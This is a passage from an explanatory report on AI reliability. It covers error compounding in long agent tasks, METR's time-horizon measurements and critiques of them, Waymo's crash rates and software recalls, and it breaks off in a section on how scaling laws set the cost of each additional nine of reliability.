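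A model can solve such problems and still fail on a slightly altered exercise, partly because a discovery needs only one success in many attempts (measured by pass@k), while a school test usually counts only the first answer. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and mathematicians can check the proofs and discard the failures. Developers also announce their models' successes more often than the failures.

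The problems are also unfamiliar in different ways. An open conjecture is new, but it is stated precisely in familiar notation, and everything in the statement matters. The kiwi question is much easier, but it includes a misleading number, and a model that usually needs every number in a problem may use that one too. GPT-5.6 Sol could prove a famous conjecture and still get stuck in a simple game because the game required it to remember what it had tried. To show how reliable models are on new mathematics, a laboratory would have to choose a set of open problems in advance and publish the result of every attempt.

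## How do small errors add up over long tasks?

An agent that fixes a program or plans a trip may take dozens or hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can therefore still fail at most long tasks. How quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on whether it can recover from mistakes, and on whether those mistakes occur at random or mostly at a few difficult steps.

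### The basic calculation

LeCun's formula for the tokens of an answer also applies to the steps of a task. If every step has the same independent chance e of an error, and any error ruins the task, an agent completes all n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
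|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To keep the same overall success rate on a task ten times as long, an agent has to cut its error rate per step to about a tenth. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

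### Where the calculation goes wrong

Many errors are not fatal, which was Miranda's objection to LeCun's argument. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repairs take extra steps, which can introduce new errors, and the agent needs some sign that a step went wrong before it can repair it.

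Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 99 routine steps, each of which the agent gets right 99.99% of the time, and one hard step that it gets right half the time. The agent finishes the task about 50% of the time. Adding another 100 routine steps lowers this only to 49%, whereas the basic calculation would predict about 25% for a task twice as long. In a case like this, longer tasks are much harder only if they contain more hard steps.

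The steps in a task also aren't independent. An agent that converts 100 invoices to a new format may write one short program to do it, so it gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If it writes a correct program 99% of the time, the whole batch is correct 99% of the time. Dependence can also make errors more likely, for example if an agent loses track of its earlier work and makes more mistakes as the task goes on.

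Repair and shared causes therefore raise the success rate above (1 − e)^n, and growing confusion lowers it below. Researchers have to test agents on tasks of different lengths to find out which effects are larger in practice.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR has produced the most widely used evidence on this question. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its method. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. If nobody attempts or finishes a task, an expert or researcher estimates the time.

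Agents then try each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

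A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because people could easily share them out. A better example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a mistake in one can cause others.

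In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR's figures were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's results on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

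### A half-life for agents

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that fitted the early results about as well as METR's. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where task length is the time a person would need. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

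This is the basic calculation with minutes in place of steps. It gives the same answer whether you treat an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. It also implies that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, horizons shrink sharply as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, so Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability would take another two years, roughly the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla.

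Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. But he noticed that people didn't fit the pattern. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their hazard rate were constant, they would have completed only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People might be better at correcting mistakes, or the figures might combine very able people with less able ones.

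### Why Ord changed his mind

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. Engineers and medical researchers often use this distribution to describe how long machines or patients last. It adds a second number, k, that lets the hazard rate change over time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of T, the success rate on a task of length t is

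success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and T is the half-life. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and when k is below 1, it falls. Ord reports that k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37.

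Ord changed his mind because k was clearly below 1 for every agent. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since an extra adjustable number almost always improves a fit. The value of k had also hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but the rate didn't fall any faster as the task went on.

METR's 80% horizons are also evidence against a constant hazard rate, which would make them a third as long as the 50% horizons. A k of 0.6 would make them about a seventh as long. Kwa and colleagues found that they were about a fifth as long, and the figures for Opus 4.6 give about a tenth.

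### Do agents get safer as they go?

A falling hazard rate may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works, but Ord pointed out in 2025 that the same pattern would appear if some tasks were riskier per minute than others. METR's data can't directly show whether an agent's risk falls as it works, because METR records whether an attempt passed, not when it went wrong.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. An agent given a task at random has a 25% chance of failing in the first hour. If it survives, its chance of failing is 17% in the second hour and 11% in the third. The hazard rate is constant within each kind of task, but attempts at the riskier tasks tend to fail early, so most of the remaining attempts are at the safer ones.

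There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If only task length and independent luck decided each attempt, a model's repeated attempts at a task would have all passed or all failed about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time. GPT-5's repeated attempts fit the same pattern. Failures cluster on particular tasks, and random slips cause fewer of them than the half-life model implies.

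Nguyen and Fithian also dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If every extra minute added its own risk, the 30-minute tasks should have been much harder than the 2-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

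The explanation matters to anyone deciding how to use an agent. If agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, a supervisor should watch the first hour most closely. If tasks differ in difficulty instead, it would be more useful to find out which kinds the agent can't do and give those to people. Pass-or-fail scores don't show whether errors cluster on hard steps within a task or on hard tasks. To find out, researchers would have to record the step at which each failed attempt went wrong.

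### What a 27-hour horizon implies at 99%

Rearranging the Weibull formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = T × (−ln p / ln 2)^(1/k)

The best models' 27-hour horizon in November 2026 is 1,620 minutes. For a 99% success rate, −ln 0.99 (about 0.01005) divided by ln 2 (about 0.693) is 0.0145. If k is 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 1,620, or about 23 minutes. If k is 0.6, 0.0145 is raised to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.00086, and the horizon is only about 84 seconds.

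| Required success rate | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k succeeds less often on short tasks but more often on very long ones. On 54-hour tasks, twice the 50% horizon, the agent would succeed 25% of the time if k is 1 and 35% of the time if k is 0.6.

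These figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR's curve fits the data as well as the Weibull, or slightly better, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which here would be roughly 28 minutes instead of 84 seconds. The curves nearly agree around the 50% mark, where estimates are most certain, and diverge at the extremes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

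Both curves are questionable this far out. For people, a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would give a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks only about once in 100 or 200 attempts, so the Weibull curve must underestimate their reliability. METR's curve doesn't always give the longer horizon. With Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of 70 minutes, it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds.

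The figure is this low partly because of how METR's curve responds to occasional failures on very easy tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it has to become shallower everywhere to allow for those failures. In its March analysis, METR tried counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

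### Why METR publishes no 99% horizons

In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. The tasks would have to be varied because a narrow set might leave out the kind that an agent fails in real use. The test suite METR introduced that month has 228 tasks in total, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

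The tasks used to measure a 99% horizon would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are impossible or have broken scoring, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. Many of the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown together. But METR acknowledges in the January note that the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% figure, since both come from the same two-parameter curve. The two horizons could therefore have grown together partly because of the method, which makes their shared growth weaker evidence than it seems. METR also notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and its published horizons are little help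 for such work.

### How far to trust the published horizons

Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model was solving so much of the task suite that the few remaining tasks had a large effect on the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, and in November it used a harder one it had built.

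Human times are another source of error. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's figures are much better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of how long they are.

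Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a 15-minute task of typical difficulty but much less often on a randomly chosen 15-minute task, and users need to know the success rate on randomly chosen tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of less than a minute, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

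METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to every attempt at every task. Moss conceded that METR does not calculate the horizon for a typical task, but still doubted that its curve captures the whole spread. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss had overestimated the variation in task difficulty by including tasks whose lengths were rough guesses. Two careful analyses of similar data thus gave 80% horizons of about one tenth and about twice the published figure, and a 99% horizon would be even harder to estimate.

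The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes the opposite criticism, that fixed success rates understate progress towards human performance because people also fail more often on longer tasks. An agent that completes 40% of month-long projects would not reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate, but it would still outperform professionals who complete 30%. The post acknowledges that METR needs better data on human performance before anyone can make this comparison precisely.

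### Work without quick feedback

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which favours agents. Developers can train models on similar tasks by rewarding correct answers, and agents often get immediate feedback from a crash or a failed test, so they can fix mistakes before continuing. In work without such feedback, later steps can build on an unnoticed mistake, so the basic calculation should be more accurate.

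Horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter in tests of visual computer use than on software tasks, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's researchers considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually matched or beat skilled people on the coding and optimisation tasks. The weak results are not clear evidence that errors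 accumulate, because scoring an argument takes few steps. A model that does it badly probably lacks judgement and would not do much better on a shorter version.

Results from inside AI companies are also lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform in its own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The average success rate for tasks of a given length can therefore hide large differences between kinds of work.

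Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's results badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He found that the 80% success horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

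Naam's projections are estimates from a separate index that combines many benchmarks, not METR measurements, and this could exaggerate the gap. But a 27-hour horizon with k at 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is still about 20 times the OpenAI figure, so the choice of index is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for an experiment that can't work or data that doesn't exist, but METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests. If a fifth of the requests at a company were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length, however few mistakes it made.

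## What have self-driving cars shown about the last errors?

Driving is the longest-running test of whether systems that depend on deep learning can become reliable. Engineers have worked on the last errors of self-driving cars for much longer than on those of office agents, and one company's cars have driven far enough without a driver for researchers to measure how often they crash.

### Forecasts that failed in both directions

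In 2009, Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Waymo's cars reached one million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023, according to the company's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million, according to Waymo's published safety figures.

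Some early forecasts were far too hopeful. In 2017 US cities were competing to host test cars, hoping for a share of a market forecast to reach $42 billion by 2025, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. In October 2025 Waymo had about 2,000 cars, according to an estimate in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a filing by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. If each car had earned $100,000 that year, the fleet would have brought in $200 million. The $42 billion may have included driver-assistance features in ordinary cars, but the driverless business was still tiny.

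Other forecasts were too pessimistic. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that existing fleets would need decades, and sometimes centuries, to prove their safety by driving. Google then had 55 test cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. The calculation was sound, but the fleet grew, and Waymo has since driven more than 200 times that distance.

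### How many miles prove that failures are rare?

If a system fails each trial independently with probability F, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − F)^n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any F that makes this chance less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest failure rate the tester can't rule out is about 3/n.

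By this rule, showing that a system is 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that an aircraft has less than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of some catastrophic failure would take three billion hours of flight without one, far more than any manufacturer could fly before selling the aircraft.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to road deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

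That figure assumes no deaths. If one death occurred, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two deaths they would need nearly 580 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer.

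Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and averaged more than three million a week over the following year, so they probably passed 275 million in July 2026. This doesn't establish that they kill fewer people than human drivers. Waymo's main safety figures combine deaths and serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone died. The 1.09 figure is also an average for all US roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. At the recent pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 50 years, or ten with a fleet five times as large.

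Testing claims about injuries takes much less driving because injuries are more common. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate below the human rate of reported injuries in 2013. With hundreds of millions of miles, researchers can compare injury rates even when some injuries occur.

Kalra and Paddock also concluded, correctly, that companies could not complete the necessary driving before putting the cars into public use. Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year the company opened its service there. Most of the evidence for the cars' safety came from running the service.

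### The insurance institute's study

Crash rates are hard to compare because human drivers and driverless-car companies report different things. Until 2025 the companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They kept the 22% that clearly or possibly met this standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. They compared these 64 with police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the same areas, because Waymo's driverless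 cars did not yet use freeways.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, though allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The Austin result is based on two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles, where average human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, the true Austin rate could be several times lower or higher than the human rate.

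A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles means that the cars completed 99.99987% of miles without a crash of this kind, which is between five and six nines. Human drivers completed 99.9996%, only about half a nine lower. Counting by the mile makes both look more reliable, because most miles contain nothing difficult. Still, these cars depend partly on neural networks and have a far lower failure rate than any agent described so far, though their job is much narrower.

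Waymo's rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower than the human rate. Part of this difference has nothing to do with driving skill, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's crashes, with or without injuries, had nobody inside to hurt. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether it is safer for them than human drivers are. Its true rate for these crashes could be anything from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

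None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence too. On the same roads, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging crashes from written reports is subjective. They also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car that beats this average makes the roads safer if it replaces typical driving, but it may not be safer than a sober, attentive driver.

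### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's more recent figures cover all 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. That second reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Because three is so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

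The reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the institute's 81%, which is reassuring because the methods differ. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For San Francisco, it assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's figure for the wider urban area is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets and area. Both analyses show a large reduction, but its size in any one city depends heavily on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison.

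### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, passing close to pupils who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and said that similar incidents had therefore probably happened.

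Waymo explained the fault that December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Police issued 12 citations for this, and there were no collisions. The recall was a software update, which Waymo finished installing on all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November.

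This fault appeared just after the fleet had passed 100 million miles. The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same, so those miles were no evidence about a fault that the next release would introduce. The car had often recognised the bus and stopped, and the fault came from a prediction that triggered the wrong priority, so the case is also a poor example of a network failing on an unfamiliar image. Waymo's report doesn't specify whether a neural network made that prediction.

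Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the fix. The district had documented 19 incidents in total, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo.

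In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents the regulator counted came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, and notes that the total count is not public.

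The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have made it much rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles, and the fleet has since driven well over 100 million. If, for example, 40 out of 100 incidents happened in those 18 million miles and the other 60 in the next 150 million, most would have come after the fix, but the rate per mile would still have fallen by about 80%. To tell whether the errors really became rarer, the regulator needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. It would also help to know how often people make the same mistake. Education Week (2026) reports that some of the security videos show human drivers passing the buses too.

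### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones within the next six months. Six cars passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

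Seven cars could make the same mistake in a day because they all ran the same software. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually doesn't. A fleet's failures are less independent than the 3/n rule assumes, and one unusual road layout can produce a cluster of them. Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars in two weeks and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

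The repair did not last. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall filing (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, which was five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

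Waymo filed two recalls that month, each covering 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the first keeps the cars off freeways until Waymo has a better way to handle closed lanes. The second covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall earlier in 2026 of Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo also had to withdraw cars during a power cut in San Francisco that knocked out traffic lights.

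These are long-tail failures, which happen in situations that are rare on ordinary trips. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash rate. Waymo's cars can therefore be safer than the average driver and still be unreliable at following instructions from road workers and police. Crash statistics also give little warning of a disaster that has nearly happened several times, such as a car hitting workers in a closed lane.

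### How much of the work does the model do?

A Waymo car combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and works in areas that the company has mapped, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If glare blinds a camera, the radar and lidar can still detect a car ahead. Waymo also narrows the range of inputs by choosing where and in what conditions to offer the service. It can narrow the range further when something goes wrong, as it did when it took its cars off the freeways.

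Waymo also has staff who can help a car from a distance. In remote assistance, a person advises the car but the car keeps control of the driving, whereas in remote operation the person drives it. The June remedy for construction zones included allowing more remote assistance and providing better information about planned closures. The federal crash database doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of help. It lists Waymo's driverless cars as having no remote operator, although the company is known to use remote assistance, so the data can't show how much the staff contribute to the low crash rate.

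People who think deep learning faces a hard barrier can fairly point to all this support, which the cars still need after 17 years of work. The cars also began to fail in new ways soon after Waymo added freeways, and their repeated problems with school buses and cones fit the view that errors on rare inputs fall slowly. Optimists can reply that the cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and crash much less often than people do, and that a hospital or an airline would not reject a safe machine because it had several sensors.

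Both sides are right, but about different claims. Waymo's record is strong evidence that safeguards outside a model can make up for its errors, at least in a job with clear limits. It is much weaker evidence that a network could drive this safely alone, because nobody has tested the same cars without the maps, extra sensors and staff.

The record fits a long delay better than a fixed error floor. The first public driverless service came eleven years after the project started, a slow version of Karpathy's march of nines. But the crash data don't show steady progress since then. Waymo's rate in the institute's study fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a drop that could be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that put Google's cars 64% below the human crash rate in 2017 and Waymo's 55% below it in 2024, close to the 68% in their own study.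 The methods differed, and the first comparison covered test cars with a safety driver on board. Waymo may have used much of its technical progress to drive in harder places without a safety driver, rather than to cut crashes further in easy ones.

Data on how often Waymo's cars request remote help would help show whether they are getting better at handling rare situations by themselves. A tenfold fall in requests per mile while Waymo added cities and roads would clearly show that they are. If requests per mile stayed level, a low crash rate could depend heavily on a growing remote workforce.

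### Other operators

Comparing Waymo with other companies would show whether its results depend on its particular design, but no other operator has published enough mileage data. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that met the institute's standard, but calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far its cars drove. The researchers judged that Cruise's cars were, or may have been, the main cause of nine of these crashes (22%), compared with ten (16%) for Waymo. This difference is weak evidence because the numbers are small and Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco.

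Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Uber's self-driving programme also closed after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in the United States every year, but they are not banned from the roads as a group. A driverless fleet may therefore need to be far safer than the average driver to stay in business, and one bad crash can end a programme long before its cars have driven enough miles to measure their death rate.

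## Does scaling bring error rates down fast enough?

Waymo's low crash rate depends on maps, extra sensors and human helpers as well as on trained models. Developers of language models have relied more on scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Larger models usually score better on average. Whether scaling can also make them reliable depends on how quickly error rates fall as models grow and how much each reduction costs.

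### What scaling laws describe

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its prediction loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. If it gives that word a probability of 50%, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and at 90% the loss is 0.11. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that average loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result as a power law in which loss is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α sets how fast the loss falls. A developer can therefore train a few small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it.

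### The price of a nine

Suppose a model's error rate on some task follows the same kind of law:

error rate = b × C^(−a)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants. Cutting the error rate tenfold requires C^a to grow tenfold, so C has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a).

| a | Computing power for one more nine | For three more nines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
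| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.3 | about 2,200 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^30 times |

If a is 0.5, a company that spent $1 million on computing for its first nine would have to spend $100 million on the second, $10 billion on the third and $1 trillion on the fourth, at constant prices. If a is 0.1, even the second nine would be unaffordable.

This is the cost reading of "hard barrier", but the same law can also produce a delay. Each nine requires the same multiple of computing power, so if available computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the nines arrive at regular intervals. If it grows tenfold a year and the exponent *a* is 0.5, each nine takes two years, which is about the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla. If *a* is 0.1, each takes ten years. The delay becomes a cost limit when developers can no longer afford that growth in computing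 power.

### Why the formula doesn't settle the matter

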